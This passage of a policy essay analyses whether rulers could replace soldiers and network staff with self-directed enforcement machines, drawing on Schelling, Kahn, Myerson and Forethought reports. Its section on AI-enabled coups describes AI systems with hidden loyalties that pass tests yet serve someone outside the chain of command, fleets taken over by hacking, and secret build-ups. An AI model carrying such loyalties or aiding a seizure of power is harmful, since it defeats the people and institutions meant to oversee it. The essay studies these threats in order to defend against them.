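Russia has addressed the same dependence with a law. According to Meduza's *Russia’s parliament passes law allowing FSB to order communications blocked* (2026), the law requires operators to cut service when the FSB, the domestic security agency, demands it, even without an alleged threat. RFE/RL's *Putin Signs New Measure Tightening FSB Control Over Russian Internet* reports that President Putin signed it on 20 February 2026. Both governments seem to see network staff as a possible obstacle and have taken steps to remove it.

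Network staff are also a weaker check on police drones than on shutdowns. They can obstruct a shutdown by delaying, because it requires them to do something unusual, whereas drones only require them to keep the network running, as they do every day for hospitals and banks. An engineer may not know that the network is carrying the drones' signals, and one who wanted to stop the drones might have to cut off everyone else as well. The drone's pilot at least sees the people below, though on a screen and from a safe distance.

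So the move from soldiers to machines transfers some power to technicians, firms and officials, but there is little evidence that they would use it against an established government. A lack of willing technicians hindered the plotters in Turkey, but they had only one night and no deputies in place, whereas a government that has been in power for years can prepare.

A legislator who wants to keep this human check should look at how many independent people and organisations the police need to fly their drones. The legislator should also look at whether the network has its own management or answers to the interior ministry, whether one official can send orders to the whole fleet, and whether the law protects an engineer or pilot who refuses an unlawful order. Flight and command logs should go to a court or another body that the police don't control, because technicians can't object to uses of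 the network they never learn about.

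## Enforcers that need no orders and bind the ruler who deploys them

A ruler who wanted to stop depending on pilots and network staff would need machines that could patrol a city, identify offences and use force without waiting for orders, under instructions the ruler had fixed in advance. No such force exists. Some Russian drones already choose their own targets in war, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter to pass on launch orders after its leaders had died, but neither polices a population. Such enforcers could carry out a ruler's threats even after the ruler wanted to call them off, and some rulers could gain from that.

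### What the ruler gains and loses

| | Soldiers | Machines under live orders | Machines under fixed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone objects to the order | Soldiers may refuse | Pilots may refuse | Nobody is there to refuse |
| The link is cut | Local officers decide | Machines follow their lost-link setting | Machines carry on |
| The ruler wants to stop | The ruler can call them off | The ruler can call them off if the link works | The ruler can't call them off |
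| The ruler dies | Soldiers choose whom to follow | Machines obey whoever holds the keys | Machines carry on |

Human enforcers can restrain a ruler without openly refusing orders. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) analyse officials who fear punishment for illegal acts once the ruler loses power. These officials put little effort into illegal orders, so the ruler may do better with a legal policy that they carry out properly. Machines don't fear punishment, so this restraint would disappear if they replaced the officials.

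The ruler would also lose the ability to correct mistakes. Suppose the machines observe 2 million people a day and wrongly treat one in a million as an offender. They would use force against two innocent people a day, or about 730 a year. If the machines were mistaking funerals for demonstrations, a police chief who noticed could ordinarily change their orders the same afternoon. The attacks would continue if nobody could change those orders.

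A ruler who worries only about disobedient soldiers can solve that problem with remotely controlled machines and keep the power to call them off. Giving up that power makes sense only for a ruler who fears losing the link to the machines, dying or backing down.

### The advantage of tied hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why someone might want to lose the power to back down. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer then makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't persuade the third party to cancel it.

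Threats can work in the same way. A shop that threatens to match a rival's prices may only be announcing what it would do anyway. But a union that threatens a long strike over a few cents would also hurt itself by striking, so the employer may not believe it. Schelling points out that such a threat needs something to make the threatener carry it out. The threatener can stake a reputation on it, sign a contract, or hand the matter to an agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change.

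A self-directed enforcer would be an agent of that kind, and therefore a commitment device. It would leave the opposition with the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster, a term Schelling borrows from accident law. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, only the other driver can prevent the crash.

### A ruler, an opposition and a machine

A simple game shows when this helps a ruler. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better.

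| Outcome | Ruler | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| No rising | 3 | 1 |
| Rising, then the ruler concedes | 1 | 3 |
| Rising, then repression | 0 | −2 |

Once an uprising has begun, a ruler who is free to choose will concede, because conceding yields a payoff of 1 and repression yields 0. The opposition foresees this and rises up, because it gets 3 if the ruler concedes and only 1 if it stays quiet. The ruler may threaten repression beforehand, but the opposition has no reason to believe the threat.

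Now suppose the ruler deploys machines that are certain to repress any rising. The opposition would get 1 by staying quiet and −2 by rising, so it stays quiet. The ruler gets 3, and the machines never have to use force.

But the opposition may doubt the threat. If it puts the chance that the machines will act at r, a rising is worth 3(1 − r) − 2r = 3 − 5r on average. This is more than 1 when r is below 0.4, so the threat fails below that level.

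If a rising happens despite the machines, the ruler can no longer concede. Let p be the chance of such a rising. The ruler then averages 3(1 − p), compared with a certain 1 for a ruler who stays free to concede. The commitment benefits the ruler only if 3(1 − p) > 1, so p must be below two thirds. This threshold excludes the machines' effects on everyone else. At p = 0.5, the ruler averages 1.5 and is better off, but the opposition averages −0.5 instead of the 3 it would have got from a free ruler.

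The ruler can do better by threatening to repress only some risings. Suppose the machines repress half of all risings, at random, and the ruler concedes in the rest. If the opposition knows this, a rising is worth only 0.5 to it, so it still stays quiet. The ruler now averages 0.5 from a rising that happens anyway, and gains from the commitment as long as p is below 0.8. But a little doubt can push the opposition's estimate of r from 0.5 to below 0.4.

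A rising could happen despite the machines for several reasons:

- People may not have heard the threat, may think it is a bluff, or may not realise that a vigil counts as a rising.
- Life under the ruler may get so bad that staying quiet is worth less than −2. A ruler who feels safe has less reason to prevent this.
- The machines may make too many mistakes. If they miss half of all risings, and the missed ones succeed, rising is worth 0.5. If they also attack quiet people a fifth of the time, staying quiet is worth only 0.4.

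*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) reaches a similar result for a whole population. In its model, an authority can silence all dissent without punishing anyone if it tolerates none, observes everything and threatens a penalty severe enough to deter even the boldest people. They also have to believe the threat completely. In a real city, where surveillance has gaps, some people would probably test the threat.

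The game also assumes that the ruler would rather concede than repress, which isn't true of many rulers. If repression were worth 2 to the ruler instead of 0, the threat to repress would be credible without a commitment device, and the ruler would gain nothing from one. A self-directed force is most useful to a ruler for whom repression would be worse than conceding, for example because it would ruin the economy.

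### The doomsday machine

In 1960 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme way for a state to tie its own hands, in a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. In another version, the United States would publish a "Criminal Code" listing everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. This version is close to a self-directed enforcer because it combines published rules, automatic detection and a punishment that nobody can stop.

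Kahn did not want anyone to build a doomsday machine. According to the Hudson Institute, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine arguably has the first four qualities, but a coding error could set it off, and nobody could control it. Kahn objected that if deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people "too automatically", with no human making the final decision. He also expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own. The first paragraph of each side's code would probably forbid the other side's machine, so the two codes would be incompatible.

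Kahn was surprised by how unanimously people rejected the idea. One reason he gave was that officials dislike a device aimed at their own population. That dislike is less likely to rule out enforcers, which would be aimed at the population on purpose and would not kill the ruler. But his main objection also applies to enforcers on a smaller scale. They could deter most uprisings and still turn one that started by mistake into a massacre that nobody could stop.

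### Known, believed and irrevocable

A threat can't deter people who don't know about it. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which borrowed Kahn's device, the Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before telling the world about it. A rogue commander sends an American plane, and its bomb sets the machine off, according to a passage published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster. A ruler would therefore have to publicise the enforcers' instructions. Cutting off the internet during a crisis could keep some people from receiving the warning.

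It is harder to convince people that the threat is irrevocable. A ruler can parade the machines, but can't easily prove that there is no secret override. The ruler also has a good reason to keep one, because using it to concede if a rising happened anyway would be worth 1 instead of 0. The opposition can work this out, and it will rise if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the ruler has an override and would use it. Suspicion can therefore lead to a rising even when no override exists, which is the worst outcome for the ruler.

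A real override weakens the ruler's commitment and creates a new way for the ruler to lose power, because someone else can seize it. A bodyguard, a programmer or a foreign intelligence service could use it to switch off the ruler's protection. If it also allows new instructions, they could take command of the whole force.

Outside inspectors could look for an override, but the ruler would have to give them access to the software and hardware. They might still miss an override, and they could learn enough from the inspection to defeat the machines.

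The machines also need power, parts and repairs. If they run for two days without recharging and the ruler controls the chargers, the ruler can stop them within two days by cutting their power. An opposition that could hold out that long might then be able to negotiate. The mechanics and power workers could also stop the machines, so even a force that needs no orders is subject to human checks. To remove those checks, the ruler would have to automate the repair shops and the power supply.

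Schelling also describes defences for the threatened side. If people have already committed themselves to an act, a threat can no longer deter them and only makes the disaster certain. A crowd that can't leave a square is in that position, whatever warning the machines broadcast.

### Why rulers struggle to keep their supporters

Rulers also need their supporters to believe their promises. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who needs "captains" to win battles for power. In its numerical example, with time measured in years, the ruler collects 90 a year and faces a challenger every five years on average. Each battle costs a captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, each captain needs at least 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so 75 of the 90 goes to them.

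After victory, a ruler who stops paying his captains and keeps everything until the next challenger arrives can expect a total value of 360, counting future income at a discount, compared with 100 if he keeps paying them. The captains foresee this and won't fight for a leader they expect to cheat them. Myerson's solution is a court where the captains can learn that the ruler has cheated one of them and can remove him at once. Cheating then brings the ruler nothing, so the captains can trust him. A leader who wants power therefore gains by creating a court that can remove him.

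A ruler who could replace the captains with machines wouldn't have to promise the machines anything. In Myerson's example, the ruler could keep the 75, minus the cost of the machines, and wouldn't need the court. But the engineers and suppliers who built the machines would be in the same position as the captains, because the ruler could discard them once the machines worked. A ruler without a court might therefore struggle to recruit them, unless the ruler paid them in advance or they didn't know what they were building.

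Armed forces strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to overthrow one, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that this is easier to manage than it sounds, because a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies.

Suppose loyalty is worth 0.5 to a general and ruling is worth 1, but only if he survives the outside threat. A coup succeeds 80 per cent of the time and reduces his payoff by 0.1. With a two-in-three chance of surviving the threat, he can expect about 0.33 from loyalty and 0.43 from a coup, so he rebels. If that chance falls to one in four, the values are about 0.13 and 0.10, so he stays loyal. A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can limit the general's strength enough to keep him loyal, though that may leave the army too weak for the threat.

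In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler. A ruler who expects a large threat provides a large army, and if the threat turns out to be small, the general can risk rebelling. They doubt theories that explain coups by rulers' inability to make credible promises to their armies. Myerson's main subject is how leaders recruit support before they win power, so both accounts could be right.

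A machine without ambitions would not face the general's temptation, but whoever can rewrite its instructions would be in the general's position. Fixed instructions would also make it harder to recover from a misjudged threat. A general who finds that an expected rebellion is only a bread protest can hold his troops back, but machines applying instructions written for a rebellion might not hold back.

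### Binding a ruler to an amnesty or a constitution

The same device could also hold a ruler to a promise that protects people. Suppose rebels are considering an amnesty, with invented payoffs again, listed as (ruler, rebels). If the rebels keep fighting, the payoffs are (0, 0). If they disarm, the payoffs are (2, 2) if the ruler keeps the promise and (3, −3) if the ruler arrests them. A ruler who is free to arrest them would do so, so the rebels keep fighting and both sides get 0. If machines would reliably protect them from arrest, the rebels could disarm and both sides could get 2.

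Rulers have gained before from limiting their own choices. Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* cites North and Weingast's argument that the English Crown became stronger by committing itself to repay its debts. Lenders trusted it more, so it could borrow much more at lower cost and pay for wars against France.

People with interests of their own normally enforce limits on a ruler. *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024) examines how a constitution can give them reasons to oppose a leader who breaks it. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain autocrats only when they give other elites access to the state, and so strengthen potential challengers. Using a machine to enforce the constitution would avoid some of the bargaining, since no one would have to give it a government post in return. But if the ruler owned the machine and could reprogram it,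 the other elites would gain no power from it.

The main questions about such a machine are therefore who writes its instructions and who can check that it follows them. The opposition, the courts and the ruler might all have to approve the instructions, inspect the software and hold separate keys for changing it. The guardianship dilemma would remain even then, because a machine strong enough to remove a ruler who broke the constitution could also remove one who obeyed it. The danger would come from a software error or a corrupt update rather than an ambitious general.

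Legal rules also leave difficult cases open. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the confusion in American law when a senior commander resists an apparently lawful presidential order to use force that might violate civil rights at home. If lawyers can't agree on what a general should do, programmers have no settled answer to build into a machine.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

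Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine a related danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They note that even dictators now depend on other people to fight, administer and work for them. AI that could replace those people would let one person, or a small group, take power without their consent. The report describes four ways to do this with military AI:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A head of state insists that the machines obey the commander-in-chief, and officials don't make clear that the law comes first. The machines then carry out an illegal order.
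- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has hidden loyalties built into its systems, which pass them on to later generations. The military eventually buys machines that pass its tests but serve someone outside the chain of command.
- **Hacking.** Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else disables some machines and takes over others. This is easier if most of the machines share the same software.
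- **A secret build-up.** A company or an official uses AI and automated factories to make a private force before anyone can react.

A plotter might not need most of the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that stopped the others from intervening. The plotter would usually want machines that follow new orders, so most of this danger doesn't require self-directed enforcers. Fixed instructions might become attractive after the coup, when the new ruler wants to deter resistance.

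Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Machines should obey the law and refuse illegal orders.
- No single person should command enough machines for a coup. Small groups of machines could answer to different officers, or large groups could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.
- More than one company should supply the machines, and the AI used to design and run them should come from independent projects. Otherwise one compromised AI system could corrupt every supplier's machines.
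- Outside auditors should look for hidden loyalties, with access to the AI's inner workings and training data.
- More speculatively, fully autonomous weapons might never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave domestic insurrections to human soldiers.
- People should have a remote off-switch that is hard-coded, so that it doesn't depend on the AI having learned to respond correctly.

The rule about obeying the law leaves open who interprets the law. If a machine tries to infer what whoever wrote its rules intended, that person gets too much power. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could use the machine for a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues have no complete solution, but recommend testing the machines on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before deployment.

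To make a threat irrevocable, a ruler would have to remove the off-switch, or at least keep everyone else from using it. An off-switch that several independent people can use is therefore good protection against self-directed enforcers. Enemies and thieves could also target it, so it needs the same kind of authentication as any recall channel.

The report accepts that a powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards, but argues that they would still help, partly because some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That seems right, and it is a reason to create the safeguards before anyone has the machines. In April 2025, the report said that the dangers depended on AI far more capable than the systems that existed then. AI has advanced a great deal since, but a coup by machines would also require armed forces to deploy the machines widely, with nobody else able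 to stop them.

### Instructions that outlive their author

A force that survives its ruler could keep enforcing the ruler's wishes for a very long time. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue fixed goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers had set it up and armed it. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They don't predict that anyone will create such an institution.

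If a machine stores its instructions in three places and follows the majority, one corrupted copy does no harm, and repairing the copies regularly would stop errors from building up. But copying also preserves any mistake in the original instructions, and it doesn't help if a bad update reaches every copy.

AI systems might also change their goals as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them to a tested state, asking fresh copies to judge difficult cases, and having many systems vote. An institution could go further and stop all research that might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this part of their argument than of the part about storing information, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably.

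They also give a reason to doubt that surviving the ruler's death would matter much to most regimes. They cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging. Coups are among the most important, and caused more than two thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to a study cited by McMahon and Slantchev. AI that replaced the soldiers and officials behind those coups would probably do more to prolong a regime than instructions that outlived its leader.

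### Would any ruler want such a force?

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research finding that autocrats often manipulate information because it costs less than open repression. The same research also describes harassment and threats that stop opposition before it grows. A self-directed force could serve that purpose, since a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. But it would be a clumsy tool for a ruler who can win with propaganda and a few arrests.

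A ruler might also distrust the machines. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI could undermine an authoritarian regime or break its laws, and that the regime couldn't punish it. An AI system can only simulate the loyalty that soldiers may feel to a party or a nation. Simulated loyalty would be enough if it were reliable, since behaviour matters more to a ruler than sincerity. But the ruler would have to rely on peacetime tests to predict how the machines would behave in a crisis, and would have no second chance if the tests were wrong.

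The strongest reason for doubt is that rulers usually want more control, and this device requires them to give some up. Kahn thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodate an adversary to the point of surrender, than buy a doomsday machine. A ruler who understood the game above might also prefer a force that only looked irrevocable, and most people would suspect the ruler of doing this.

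A state could still end up with a similar force without choosing to. Its police might first let machines keep operating when the link fails, then stop requiring a person to approve each use of force, and later remove an off-switch because an intruder had used it. There could be a reasonable security argument for each change. After the last one, the ruler might discover during a crisis that nobody could stop the machines in time. If the opposition didn't know this either, the ruler would have lost the ability to back down without gaining any deterrence.
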